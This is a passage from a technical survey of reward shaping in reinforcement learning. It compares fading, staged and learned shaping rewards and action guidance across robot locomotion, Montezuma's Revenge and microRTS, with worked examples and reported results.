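Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, used a trigger to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot. In simulation, the robot had 6 seconds to reach a target 1 to 5 metres away, across ground with stairs, gaps, pits and obstacles. It received a task reward only in the last second, proportional to 1/(1 + d²), where d was its distance from the target in metres. Because this reward is so sparse, they added an exploration reward equal to the cosine of the angle between the robot's motion and the direction of the target.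 This reward is 1 when the robot moves straight towards the target and −1 when it moves straight away.

The training program drops this exploration reward once the task reward, not the share of successful episodes, reaches 50 percent of its maximum. A robot that stops exactly 1 metre short of the target earns 50 percent, but Rudin and colleagues count an attempt as successful only within 0.5 metres, where the reward reaches 80 percent. A robot that never moves would average about 15 percent. The program therefore drops the exploration reward when robots have learned to head for the target, well before they can reach it reliably.

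The exploration reward is worth removing early because it penalises a robot for stepping back to get round an obstacle. It also ignores speed, so a robot could earn 9 by taking ten slow steps towards the target and one quick leap back to its starting point, then repeat the loop for more reward. Rudin and colleagues report no such loop, and the reward disappeared after a few of the 2,000 training iterations.

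They did not train a robot that kept the exploration reward, so they did not test the trigger directly. They did test a different permanent reward, given for closeness to the target at every step instead of only at the end of the episode. With that reward, the robot could not reliably get round obstacles and could cross gaps of only 0.65 metres, compared with 1.2 metres with the end-of-episode reward.

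Rudin and colleagues kept one other shaping term throughout training, a penalty for standing still far from the target. Without it, the robot did best under discounting by putting off the penalties for walking, so it waited and then sprinted at the last moment. Removing this term along with the exploration reward would have brought the waiting back.

### Replacing the reward in stages

Some designers replace the whole reward between stages of training. *HARL-A* (Peterson, Allred and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which robots of different shapes compete at sumo, soccer and a pursuit game. For sumo, the four-legged robot first learns to walk, with shaping terms for its gait and a reward for reaching a goal. It then learns to push a block out of the ring, with rewards for approaching the block, moving it towards the edge and pushing it out. In the last stage an opponent replaces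 the block, and the reward depends only on the result of the match. A team gains reward when an opposing robot leaves the ring, and loses reward when one of its own leaves or time runs out.

Each stage starts from the policy that the previous stage produced. This requires the robot's input to stay the same size, so Peterson and colleagues reserve places for information the robot does not need yet and fill them with zeros. The walking robot, for example, has zeros where the block's position will later go. The soccer game has two stages, one for handling the ball alone and one with an opponent.

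The sumo policies win more often against a fixed early policy as training goes on, and they show tactics that no reward term described. Wheeled rovers attack the legs of the walking robots, and the walking robots drag the rovers out of the ring. But Peterson and colleagues do not compare staged training with training on the match result alone, so the case for using stages rests on their reasoning and on earlier work such as that of Bansal and colleagues.

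### When the skill has not formed

A fixed schedule can remove the shaping reward too early. If α reaches zero before a kicker has learned to reach the ball, every match ends in −1,000, and the kicker has as little to learn from as a looping agent that loses its bonus before it has ever earned the base reward. The risk is smaller in Sumo, because when two unsteady humanoids meet, one usually falls first and the other wins. This may be why Bansal and colleagues gave Kick and Defend twice as long, though they do not explain the choice.

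The best length for a fixed fading schedule is also hard to predict. *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026) studies a related case, a language-model agent trained with guidance from a teacher model whose influence fades over time. The best length for a linear fade differed across three sets of tasks. A fade of 20 training steps performed nearly as well on average as a method that adapts to the gap between teacher and student, but the researchers found that length only by trying several.

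A trigger that changes the reward once the agent has learned the skill may never fire. In *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) compared triggers with fixed schedules for adding reward terms during training instead of removing them. Their simulated robots first learned a task, then trained with added penalties for behaviour such as jerky or wasteful movement. Adding the penalties after 250,000 steps gave worse results than adding them after 500,000 or a million steps, or using any of three triggers, but better results than including them from the start.

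Two of the triggers used fixed thresholds, one for the task reward and one for how well the policy exploited its critic. On a task with a simulated fish, the agent reached neither threshold, so the second stage never began. Freitag and colleagues preferred the third trigger, which fires when the task reward stops improving. Because the reward can also be flat before it starts to rise, this trigger fires only if the agent earns at least 1.5 times as much as a random policy.

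If a trigger that removes shaping never fires, the agent has permanent shaping, as in Bansal and colleagues' comparison. This is most likely when the agent is exploiting the shaping reward, because an agent that stands in the ring and never attacks will not reach a threshold for wins. A fixed schedule would remove the shaping reward on time, but the agent might then have little else to learn from. A trigger with a deadline combines the two approaches. With or without a deadline, the trigger should measure only the base reward, because a threshold on the total reward could fire when the agent has only become better at the exploit.

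Triggers also depend on stable training. Rudin and colleagues warn that their method is so sensitive that changing the random seed can make a run fail. In a failed run, the task reward might never reach half its maximum, so the exploration reward would stay.

Staged training leaves time to inspect the policy before the reward changes, unlike an automatic clock or trigger. The risk is the size of the change. If the robot in HARL-A still walks badly when block pushing begins, the new reward has no gait terms to correct it, so its walking can improve only through its success with the block. Freitag and colleagues got broadly similar results whether they switched rewards at once or over 50,000 to 200,000 steps, with a slight advantage for longer transitions. But their second reward still included the first, whereas the sumo reward replaces the block reward completely.

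Most of these methods change the reward in one direction only, but *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) describes a trigger that can reverse. A legged robot learns to explore a maze, and in some episodes it gets help in the form of nearby goals to walk to. As it covers more of the maze, a coefficient rises, the share of episodes with goals falls, and penalties on its movement grow. If coverage is poor or an episode ends early, the coefficient falls and the help returns. The robot has little incentive to fail on purpose, because the help arrives in later episodes and ordinary training maximises the return of each episode separately.

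## Montezuma's Revenge: performance lost as the bonus reached zero

Bansal and colleagues' wrestlers received a base reward at the end of every match, so they could keep learning after their shaping reward had faded. The Atari game Montezuma's Revenge gives rewards far less often. The player has to climb ladders, cross gaps and avoid a skull before scoring any points. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes and colleagues trained agents on this game with a novelty bonus and lowered its weight to zero by halfway through training. The scores fell as the weight neared zero and never recovered, even though their method is proven to leave the best policy unchanged.

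### Two value estimates and a fading coefficient

That method is Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES). Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues designed it for shaping rewards of unknown quality, which they call advice. They described it in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) and published a journal version in 2022.

An earlier method tried to turn any advice into a potential during training. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in its proof. In a four-cell grid with a reward for moving away from the goal, an agent using that method never settled on the best route. They derived a correction, but an agent using the corrected method learned more slowly than one without advice, even when the advice was good.

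PIES keeps the advice out of the base reward altogether. For each action in each state, the agent learns two separate estimates. Q(s, a) is the expected return in base reward, and A(s, a) is the expected return in advice. The agent then prefers the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

The coefficient ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, so a larger C means a slower decay.

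Suppose the base estimates are 0.9 for a good move and 0.6 for a bad one, while the advice estimates are 0 for the good move and 0.5 for the bad one. At ξ = 1 the agent prefers the bad move, by 1.1 to 0.9. If the estimates stay the same, it switches to the good move once ξ drops below 0.6. ξ reaches 0.6 after 20 episodes with C = 50 and after two with C = 5.

In the four-cell grid, the PIES agent found the best route even with bad advice. Good advice helped it only slightly, because an agent without advice also learned the grid in a few episodes. The gain was clearer on a 20 by 20 grid, where the advice rewarded every move right or down towards the goal, and in cart-pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright.

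Behboudian and colleagues tuned C separately for each kind of advice. The best values in the small grid were 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so the agent dropped bad advice ten times as fast. Satsangi and Behboudian (2023) acknowledge in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* that choosing a good schedule requires knowing the quality of the advice in advance, which designers usually don't.

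### What the guarantee covers

When ξ reaches zero, the PIES agent becomes an ordinary learner with an unusual starting point. Behboudian and colleagues used Sarsa, which updates the value of an action from the reward and the value of the next action the agent actually takes. With a table of values, Sarsa converges to the best policy if it meets the conditions that Q-learning needs, including endless exploration, and the agent also shifts gradually towards the actions that look best. PIES has the same guarantee under the same conditions.

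The guarantee therefore holds only in the limit of endless training, with no bound on how long learning takes, and it fails if the agent stops exploring too soon. While the agent follows bad advice, Q estimates the base reward that this behaviour earns. Removing the advice does not change those estimates, and the agent needs new experience to correct them.

A constant bonus can do only limited harm if it is small. Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, use a bonus for actions that were common in the agent's own best episodes, with a weight that falls to zero. If a bonus is never larger than b in either direction, it can change the discounted return of any policy by at most

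b/(1 − γ)

A bonus of size at most b per step shifts a policy's return by at most b/(1 − γ), the total from earning b on every step forever. The best policy may look worse by this amount and another policy may look better by the same amount, so the policy that is best under the shaped reward can fall short of the true best by at most 2b/(1 − γ). With a bonus of 0.01 and a discount of 0.99, a policy's return shifts by at most 1, and the loss is at most 2.

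Lowering the weight to zero stops the bonus from distorting the reward, but Pham and colleagues note that it does not undo the agent's earlier updates. An agent trained with the bonus therefore does not become the agent it would have been without it.

### The test

Forbes and colleagues used PPO with a novelty bonus from random network distillation, the copying-error method described in the section on mazes. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent can exploit this bonus by seeking out risky situations, a behavior known as "dancing with skulls". A designer might therefore want the bonus to reach zero by the end of training.

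Forbes and colleagues adapted PIES to this setting by lowering the weight of the bonus itself, instead of adding an advice estimate when the agent chose an action. The bonus started at a weight of 1, the default from the original work on this method. The weight fell by 1/15,000 after every training iteration, so it reached zero at iteration 15,000, halfway through training. Each of the 20 runs took about 30 hours.

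The agents did well at first, but their scores dropped rapidly as the weight approached zero and stayed low for the second half. The final gap between these agents and the 20 that kept the full bonus had a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The timing of the drop is therefore stronger evidence that fading did harm than the comparison with a permanent bonus.

Two methods that later subtract the bonus also failed. PBIM cancels the whole bonus on the last step of an episode, which can be step 4,500. At a discount of 0.99, the penalty for a bonus from the first step is then about 10¹⁹ times the bonus. The agents soon learned to stand still and never scored, though Forbes and colleagues ran each of PBIM's two versions only once. Generalized Reward Matching subtracts each bonus after a fixed delay. It worked best with a delay of one step, but over ten runs both of its versions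 still scored significantly below the agents with the full bonus.

Forbes and colleagues interpret the PIES result to mean that the method can preserve the best policy or let the agent use the bonus effectively, but struggles to do both at once.

### Correcting the bonus instead of removing it

Their alternative, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), keeps the bonus and changes it only where it would reverse a preference based on the base reward. It needs two critics, one for the base reward and one for the bonus. For each action, it compares the value of the current state with the value of taking that action:

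gap = (V_base + V_bonus) − (Q_base + F + γV′_bonus)

Here V_base and V_bonus are the two critics' estimates for the current state, Q_base is the value of the action in base reward, F is the bonus for the action, and V′_bonus is the bonus value of the next state. A negative gap means that the action looks better than the policy's usual behaviour once the bonus counts. The correction depends on whether the action is worse than usual in base reward:

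- If Q_base is below V_base, ADOPS adds min(0, gap − ε) to the bonus, where ε is a tiny positive number. This lowers the bonus if it has made a worse action look as good as usual or better.
- Otherwise, ADOPS adds max(0, gap). This raises the bonus if it has made a good action look worse than usual.

The table lists four made-up actions in a state where V_base is 5 and V_bonus is 2, so the total to compare with is 7.

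| Action | Q_base | Bonus F | γV′_bonus | Total | Correction to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 7.8 | −0.8 |
| B | 4.5 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 0 |
| C | 5.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 6.6 | +0.4 |
| D | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0 |

Action A is worse than usual in base reward but looks better because of its bonus, so ADOPS reduces the bonus until the total is just below 7. Action C has the opposite problem, so ADOPS increases its bonus slightly. B and D keep their bonuses because those bonuses don't change whether the actions look better or worse than usual.

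The proof that ADOPS preserves the best policies assumes exact values and a learner that settles only on stable policies, those that no small, strictly preferred change can displace. Real critics make errors, especially early in training. If the base critic wrongly gives a useful action a slightly lower value than the others, ADOPS cuts any bonus that would have led the agent to try it.

A variant called ADOPES allows for this by multiplying the correction by a coefficient that rises from 0 to 1 during training, while the bonus keeps its full weight. ADOPES therefore starts out identical to PIES but ends training with a corrected bonus instead of none.

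ADOPS, ADOPES and ADOPES with the bonus at half weight all finished well above PIES (p < 0.001 for each). ADOPES also finished above the agents with the plain bonus (p = 0.038), though this is modest evidence because the researchers compared several methods with the same baseline.

### Was the bonus still needed?

The timing of the drop is consistent with the agents still depending on the bonus. If they had only stopped exploring, their scores should have levelled off, because they would have kept earning the points they already knew how to reach. Their scores fell, so they also stopped doing things they had learned.

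One likely reason for the loss is that the bonus also gave value to the familiar rooms on the way to new ones. The critic for the bonus passes the value of new rooms back along the path, which is part of why the agent crosses rooms it already knows. Without the bonus, only distant base rewards give the agent a reason to follow the route. Once it drifts away and stops scoring, it has no signal to lead it back.

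Halving the bonus in ADOPES made it learn faster than the other versions, and Forbes and colleagues conclude that the default weight of 1 was too high. PIES agents probably did well in the first half because the weight passed through better values on its way to zero, but this does not explain why their performance later collapsed.

The loss in performance suggests a simpler remedy, which is to lower the weight to some positive value and keep it there. Forbes and colleagues tested only one rate of decay for PIES, and every schedule ended at zero. They reported no runs with a plain bonus at a constant half weight. Without those runs, it is hard to tell how much of ADOPES's advantage comes from its correction and how much from keeping a bonus.

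### What a falling weight does to the learner

A third explanation is that the changing weight disrupted training. Bahrpeyma points out that guarantees for shaping rewards concern which policies are best, not how a neural network learns while the reward changes. A critic trained on the sum of base and shaping reward has to predict a total that shrinks as the weight fades, so its estimates are too high until it catches up.

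This matters most when the critic's estimates adjust faster in some places than in others. Suppose the bonus has gone and neither a corridor nor the side room next to it leads to any reward. The agent has visited the corridor often, so the critic overestimates its value by only 0.1, but the agent has seldom visited the room, and the critic still overestimates its value by 0.3. At a discount of 0.99, stepping into the room gives δ = 0.99 × 0.3 − 0.1, or about 0.2, so the agent learns to enter the room although nothing there earns reward any more.

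Forbes and colleagues used separate critics for the base reward and the bonus, which weakens this explanation for their result. The base critic never trained on the bonus, so the falling weight could not directly shift its targets, though the critic still had to adapt to a changing policy.

Even a potential-based reward can lose its guarantee if its weight changes during an episode. Multiplying the whole shaping reward by the current weight w gives

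w(γΦ(s′) − Φ(s))

If the next step has a lower weight, the terms no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma gives the correct form, in which each potential carries the weight that applied when the agent was in that state:

γw′Φ(s′) − wΦ(s)

where w′ is the weight on arrival in s′. Changing the weight only between episodes also avoids the problem, because w is then constant within each episode and wΦ is an ordinary potential.

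Many algorithms that learn action values store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. Each stored reward includes the bonus weight that applied when the agent earned it. If the weight falls linearly from 1 to 0 over five million steps and the buffer holds the last million, the oldest stored rewards have a weight 0.2 higher than the current one during the decline. After the weight reaches zero, the agent continues to train on some old bonuses for another million steps.

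Storing the base reward and the shaping reward separately lets the program apply the current weight each time it draws a sample. For a potential-based reward, the program has to recompute both terms with that weight. If two neighbouring states each have a potential of 10, the discount is 0.99 and the weight has fallen from 0.8 to 0.2, the shaping reward for moving between them was originally −0.08 and is now −0.02. If the program updates only the arrival term, it gets 1.98 − 8 = −6.02, a large penalty where there should be almost none.

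Even after the rewards are recomputed, the critic's target keeps changing. Bahrpeyma suggests changing the potential only at set intervals and then clearing or reweighting the replay buffer, though this discards useful experience. He found no controlled study comparing these options. PPO trains only on fresh experience, so old rewards in a buffer cannot explain the fall in performance on Montezuma's Revenge.

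A reward normaliser creates another problem. It divides each reward by a running estimate of how much rewards vary, so that the critic receives rewards of a similar size throughout training. Suppose it works on the sum of the bonus and the base reward, and the typical variation is 1 for the bonus and 0.1 for the base reward. At full weight it divides by about 1. After the bonus has gone and the running estimate has caught up, it divides by 0.1, so every base reward becomes ten times as large. If the normaliser instead works on the shaping reward alone, after the program has applied the weight, it divides the weight back out and the bonus barely fades. The program should normalise first and apply the weight afterwards.

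Forbes and colleagues divided the base reward by a fixed 1,000, so its scale did not drift in this way. Their agents performed significantly worse without that division, showing that training was sensitive to the size of the rewards. PPO's objective also usually includes a term that encourages random actions. If that term's weight stays fixed while the bonus fades, it has more influence over the policy, and the added randomness can easily disrupt a long sequence of precise jumps. Forbes and colleagues did not test for this effect.

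The most plausible explanation for the drop in performance is still that the base reward was too rare to sustain the route by itself. A run that fades the bonus while strengthening the base reward or reducing the random-action term would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Weights set by data

A fixed schedule fades the shaping reward whether or not it is still useful. Satsangi and Behboudian replace the PIES schedule with a choice at the start of each episode between following the advice and following the agent's own base estimates. The simplest version picks each with equal probability. It never drops the base estimates, but it permanently drops the advice once the average return from following it falls below the average from following the base estimates.

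Comparing returns too early can favour bad advice, because the agent is still learning. In one of the grid tests, the advice led to a nearby exit worth 5, while the real goal was worth 100. A standard rule, which mostly chose whichever option had earned more so far, kept following the advice. Two versions that also estimated how much each option could still improve found the real goal.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the weight vary by state and action, and learn it from the base reward. Their method, BiPaRS, alternates between training the policy on the base reward plus the weighted shaping reward and updating the weights. To update the weights, it estimates how a small change in each one would have changed the new policy, then moves them in the direction that would have earned more base reward. One version makes that estimate by giving the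 policy the weights as an input. The other two trace the effect of the weights through the policy's updates, one through only the latest update and the other through all of them.

Hu and colleagues tested learned weights on cart-pole with a deliberately harmful shaping reward, a penalty of 0.1 whenever the agent reduced the pole's lean. The only base reward was −1 when the pole fell, and an episode lasted at most 200 steps. An agent that took the penalty at full weight did badly throughout training. When the agent could apply a force of any size, the two versions that trace the policy's updates kept the pole up for about 180 steps, close to the result of plain PPO without the penalty. The version that gives the weights to the policy as input reached about 130. The learned weights had become negative, which turned the penalties into rewards for balancing the pole, whereas a schedule that ends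 at zero can only remove a harmful reward.

The agent learned even faster in this test with a single weight for all states, because the shaping reward was harmful everywhere. When Hu and colleagues made the shaping reward helpful when the pole leaned right and harmful when it leaned left, the single weight did worse and the state-dependent weights did best.

BiPaRS suits cart-pole because the pole falls often in early training, so the base reward soon shows which weights help. In Montezuma's Revenge, BiPaRS has no basis for choosing its weights if the agent has never scored. There is also no proof that BiPaRS preserves the best policy. Bahrpeyma found no method in his survey that both chose its shaping reward by measured performance and guaranteed exactly the same best policies, though he does not claim that such a method is impossible.

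EIPO, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, adjusts the weight of a novelty bonus automatically. According to Forbes and colleagues, it lowers the weight when exploration is unnecessary and raises it when the agent needs to explore. They object that it lacks a guarantee and requires extra networks and computation. But unlike the PIES schedule, EIPO can restore a bonus that has faded too early. Forbes and colleagues did not test EIPO, so their experiments do not show whether restoring the bonus would have brought the scores back.

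## A real-time strategy game: keeping the shaping reward away from the final policy

On Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' scores collapsed as their bonus faded. Another option is to keep the rewards fixed and gradually reduce the help that one agent gives another. In *Action Guidance*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained a main agent on the base reward only, while an auxiliary agent trained on the shaped reward and chose most of the actions for both agents early in training.

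They tested the method on microRTS, a simple strategy game built for AI research. Workers gather resources and put up buildings, barracks produce combat units, and each player tries to destroy the other. In Huang and Ontañón's version, the map is 10 by 10 squares and the agent orders one unit at a time. Each order combines a unit, an action type and several settings, which makes about 92 million combinations, many of them invalid. An untrained agent is therefore unlikely to win by chance.

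### One set of games for two agents

Both agents learn from the same games:

1. At each step, the program picks the auxiliary agent with probability ε and the main agent with probability 1 − ε.
2. The chosen agent samples an action from its own policy, and the game carries it out.
3. The program records the base reward and the shaped reward for that step.
4. After each batch of play, the main agent updates on the base reward and the auxiliary agent on the shaped reward. Each learns from every step, including those on which the other agent moved.
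5. ε stays at 0.95 for a "shift" period, then falls linearly over an "adaptation" period.

Huang and Ontañón compared three schedules for ε.

| Schedule | Steps at 0.95 | Steps of linear decline | Final ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short adaptation | 800,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Long adaptation | 2,000,000 | 7,000,000 | 0 |
| Mixed policy | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.5 |

The main agent gets little chance to try its own plans until ε is low. Halfway through the decline to zero, at ε = 0.475, it makes ten moves in a row about 0.2 percent of the time. At ε = 0.1, it does so about 35 percent of the time.

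Their settings list 1,000,000 training steps in total, too few for even the short schedule to finish, yet they describe learning curves that continue past that point. It is therefore unclear how long each agent trained alone after the guidance ended.

### Learning from another agent's moves

The main agent has to correct for the fact that it did not choose most of the moves. If the auxiliary agent takes an action half the time and the main agent would take it 5 percent of the time, the action is ten times as common in the data as it should be. The correction is an importance weight:

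ρ = (main agent's probability of the action) / (probability under the policy that chose it)

In this example, ρ is 0.1. An exact correction would multiply these ratios over the whole episode, but the product varies wildly. Over 100 steps, a ratio of 0.9 at every step multiplies to about 0.00003, and a ratio of 1.1 to about 14,000. Huang and Ontañón instead use the ratio for each step separately and clip it as PPO does. The policy update maximises

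min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.9, 1.1) × A)

where A is the action's advantage in base reward, and the clip holds ρ between 0.9 and 1.1. The table shows the effect of this term on an action that the auxiliary agent takes with probability 0.5.

| Main agent's probability | ρ | If the action was better than expected | If it was worse than expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | Rises, until it reaches 0.55 | No change |
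| 0.50 | 1.0 | Rises, until it reaches 0.55 | Falls, until it reaches 0.45 |
| 0.60 | 1.2 | No change | Falls, until it reaches 0.45 |

PPO's clip ordinarily keeps a policy close to its previous version, but here it pulls the main agent towards the auxiliary agent's probabilities for actions that turned out well in base reward, so Huang and Ontañón describe the method as partly a form of imitation.

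Weighting each step separately leaves an error, because the ratio corrects only for the choice of action at that step. Early in training, the auxiliary agent still makes most of the moves that follow, so the advantage measures how good an action is if the auxiliary agent plays on from there. An early attack can look poor because the auxiliary agent would then send the units home to gather resources.

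### Skipping updates without reward

In early experiments, the main agent sometimes learned nothing useful. Huang and Ontañón suspected that too many updates on play that earned no reward made its policy settle too early on a few actions. They added a rule called Positive Learning Optimization, which skips an agent's update when the latest batch contains none of the reward that agent learns from.

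The rule also limits the damage if the auxiliary agent falls into a bonus loop. A loop that never earns base reward produces no updates for the main agent, so the main agent does not learn the loop. But the main agent does not learn anything else either, and would be almost untrained when the guidance began to fade.

### Three tasks

The three tasks increase in difficulty. In the last one, the opponent is a bot that acts at random but is five times as likely to attack, harvest or return resources as to do anything else.

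| Task | Base reward | Shaped reward for the auxiliary agent |
|---|---|---|
| LearnToAttack | 1 for each valid attack order | Base reward, plus the reduction in distance between the enemy base and the agent's nearest unit |
| ProduceCombatUnits | 1 for each combat unit | 7 for each combat unit; 1 for each building, each harvest and each return of resources |
| DefeatRandomEnemy | 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | 5 for a win; 7 for each combat unit; 1 for each harvest, return, worker and valid attack order; 0.2 for each building; 0.2 times the reduction in distance to the enemy base |

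The distance term is harmless on its own because, apart from discounting, it is potential-based. The other terms in DefeatRandomEnemy are more dangerous. A win is worth 5, less than the reward for one combat unit or for harvesting and returning three resources. Winning also ends the game, so the agent can't collect any more reward.

Huang and Ontañón trained ten agents with each method on each task. The table gives the average score in base reward, followed by the spread between runs. "Skip" marks agents that used the skipping rule.

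| Method | LearnToAttack | ProduceCombatUnits | DefeatRandomEnemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward only | 3.30 ± 5.04 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.07 ± 0.03 |
| Base reward only, skip | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.01 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |
| Shaped reward only | 10.00 ± 0.00 | 9.57 ± 0.30 | 0.08 ± 0.17 |
| Guidance, short | 11.00 ± 0.01 | 2.95 ± 4.48 | −0.06 ± 0.04 |
| Guidance, short, skip | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 9.48 ± 0.51 | −0.05 ± 0.03 |
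| Guidance, long | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 8.31 ± 2.62 | 0.11 ± 0.35 |
| Guidance, long, skip | 11.00 ± 0.01 | 6.96 ± 4.04 | 0.52 ± 0.35 |
| Guidance, mixed | 11.00 ± 0.00 | 9.67 ± 0.17 | 0.40 ± 0.37 |
| Guidance, mixed, skip | 10.67 ± 0.12 | 9.36 ± 0.35 | 0.30 ± 0.42 |

Agents trained on the base reward alone mostly failed. Their average score on the easiest task was 3.30, which is what ten runs would average if three scored 11 and seven scored 0. On the hardest task, the best guided agents won far more often than they lost, while the shaped agents scored only slightly above zero.

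No schedule was best on every task. The short schedule with skipping did well at producing units but was no better than the unguided agents at winning games. The long schedule with skipping was best at winning games, but some of its runs failed at producing units. On ProduceCombatUnits, skipping made the short schedule work but made the long one worse, and Huang and Ontañón call the evidence for skipping inconclusive. A designer would still have to tune the schedule for each task, as with annealing.

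### What the agents did differently

The agents' play shows the effect of the shaped reward more clearly than the scores. In one DefeatRandomEnemy example, an agent trained on the shaped reward had built workers, a barracks and combat units and was attacking, but had not won by game time 6,000, whereas an agent trained with guidance was about to win at time 440. The shaped agents learned a variety of strategies, probably because very different games earned similar shaped rewards. The guided agents on the long schedule with skipping almost always learned to attack immediately with their workers, an efficient way to beat a random opponent.

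On ProduceCombatUnits, the shaped agents gathered every resource on the map before making any combat units. In Huang and Ontañón's example, a shaped agent had three units at time 1,410, while a guided agent, which gathered and produced at the same time, had three at time 890. The shaped agents and the agents on the short schedule with skipping have almost identical average scores, because the score counts units regardless of when the agent made them. The discount, however, makes earlier units worth more to the main agent. The main agent's score fell between about one and two million steps, while it was abandoning the auxiliary agent's order of play, and then recovered.

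The agents on the long schedule with skipping kept the auxiliary agent's habit of gathering everything first, although they had never received a reward for gathering. Huang and Ontañón suggest that longer guidance helps the main agent find the base reward reliably but also biases how it does the task. The learning rate may have contributed, since it fell linearly to zero over training and an agent that became independent late in the run would have been unable to change its behaviour much.

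### Keeping half the guidance

The mixed policy never becomes independent of the auxiliary agent, which still chooses half the moves at the end. The mixed policy did well on all three tasks, with or without skipping. Huang and Ontañón suggest that the auxiliary agent may also benefit from what the main agent learns, and that the two can be seen as one agent that combines two reward functions.

This variant gives up the protection the method was meant to provide. An auxiliary agent that favors gathering over winning still makes half the decisions, and the main agent learns to play well alongside it. At ε = 0.5, the main agent makes ten moves in a row only 0.1 percent of the time, so it can hardly ever carry out a long plan alone. The mixed policy's good scores show that the auxiliary agent's moves were useful in these tasks, but it is unclear from those scores how the main agent would play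 by itself, or what would happen if the auxiliary agent had learned a serious exploit.

### Guidance compared with annealing

An agent trained with a fading shaping weight first learns to value the shaping reward and later has to unlearn whatever the base reward does not support. PIES learns separate estimates for the two kinds of reward, as action guidance does, but adds them together when it chooses an action. Under action guidance, the main agent's reward never changes, so its critic does not have to track a fading weight. That reward gives the main agent no incentive to exploit the shaping reward, and the agent copies an auxiliary agent's move only if the move turned out well in base reward.

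The main agent can only judge moves that appear in its games, and at first the auxiliary agent makes nearly all of them. If a better strategy starts with a move that the auxiliary agent never tries, the main agent has to discover it alone after the guidance fades. The gathering habit shows that this kind of bias can survive in an agent whose reward was correct from the first step.

Huang and Ontañón gave their shaped agents the full shaped reward throughout training, with a small reward for winning. A larger reward for winning might have closed part of the gap. They did not train an agent with an annealed shaping reward, so their results do not show which repair works better.

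### A competition winner with a reward schedule

Later microRTS agents mostly returned to a single policy. The best agent in *Gym-μRTS* (2021), by Huang, Ontañón and two colleagues, won 91 percent of its games against a varied set of bots on one 16 by 16 map. It trained on a shaped reward, and the same problem appeared. Runs that earned nearly the same shaped reward could differ drastically in how often they won.

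*A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes RAISocketAI, which in 2023 became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to win the microRTS competition. It learned from three rewards: a shaped reward for activities such as producing units, a win-or-loss reward, and a reward for having more valuable units than the opponent. Each reward had its own critic, and the program combined the three advantage estimates using weights that changed over 300 million steps.

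| Steps (millions) | Shaped | Win or loss | Value of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–90 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 150–180 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 240–300 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The weights changed linearly between these phases. Goodfriend describes the end of training as using only the win-or-loss reward, but the schedule keeps a weight of 0.01 on the value of units.

Separate critics avoid one problem with annealing, because the reward each critic predicts stays the same while the weights change. They also allow different discounts for different rewards. RAISocketAI used 0.99 for the shaped reward and 0.999 for the other two, so wins far in the future still counted.

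After training on this schedule, the agent matched the earlier 91 percent win rate against the same bots, but it beat CoacAI, the 2020 winner, in only 20 percent of games. Goodfriend then trained it further, with half its games against either CoacAI alone or both CoacAI and Mayari, the 2021 winner. After that, it won about 90 percent of games against each. He also trained separate versions for three maps, starting with almost pure win-or-loss reward, bringing the shaped reward back to a weight of 0.4 in the middle, and removing it again.

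RAISocketAI won 72 percent of its competition games. Two of the organisers' baseline programs, which were not eligible to win, had higher overall win rates, but RAISocketAI beat both in direct matches. It won nearly every game on one 16 by 16 map and about a third of its games on the largest map. Goodfriend credits the victory to the extra rounds of training and the map-specific versions. He did not train an agent without the reward schedule, so the schedule's contribution is unknown.

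### Permanent shaping in 2026

An agent can sometimes play well even if its shaping reward is never removed. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) keeps the game reward fixed throughout training. A win earns 10 and a loss −10, while each order to gather or return a resource earns 0.3, each order to produce a combat unit 0.5, and each attack order against an enemy 0.6. Seventeen attack orders are therefore worth more than a win before discounting, even if they do no damage. Leenders and colleagues acknowledge that this reward may not rank policies by win rate.

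They trained one ordinary PPO agent on this reward and another that also learned to follow commands such as "build heavy units". For commands about army composition, the second agent received extra reward for progress towards a barracks, but only when it exceeded its best progress since the command began. This is the same rule as rewarding only a new furthest position in Sonic, and it stops the agent from earning the reward repeatedly by saving and spending resources.

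On one map, both agents won at least 95 percent of decided games against nine of the twelve opponents. Against RAISocketAI, the strongest of the twelve, the command-following agent won 34 percent of decided games and the ordinary agent won 1 percent. This gap does not measure the effect of shaping, because the two agents shared the game reward. Each result comes from a single training run.

Hand-written strategies also remain competitive. The scripted program TMA won the 2024 competition. *InnateCoder* (2025) reports that a system that writes strategies as programs won more than 70 percent of its matches against a PPO agent after each had trained for 300 million steps.

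### Replacing the shaped explorer

Goodfriend later replaced the shaped reward with examples of good play. A new network first learned to imitate three scripted bots, including CoacAI and Mayari, and its critic learned to predict wins and losses from the same games. PPO then trained the network on the win-or-loss reward alone. As in action guidance, the early behaviour and the reward come from different sources, but here the early behaviour comes from bots that already win games.

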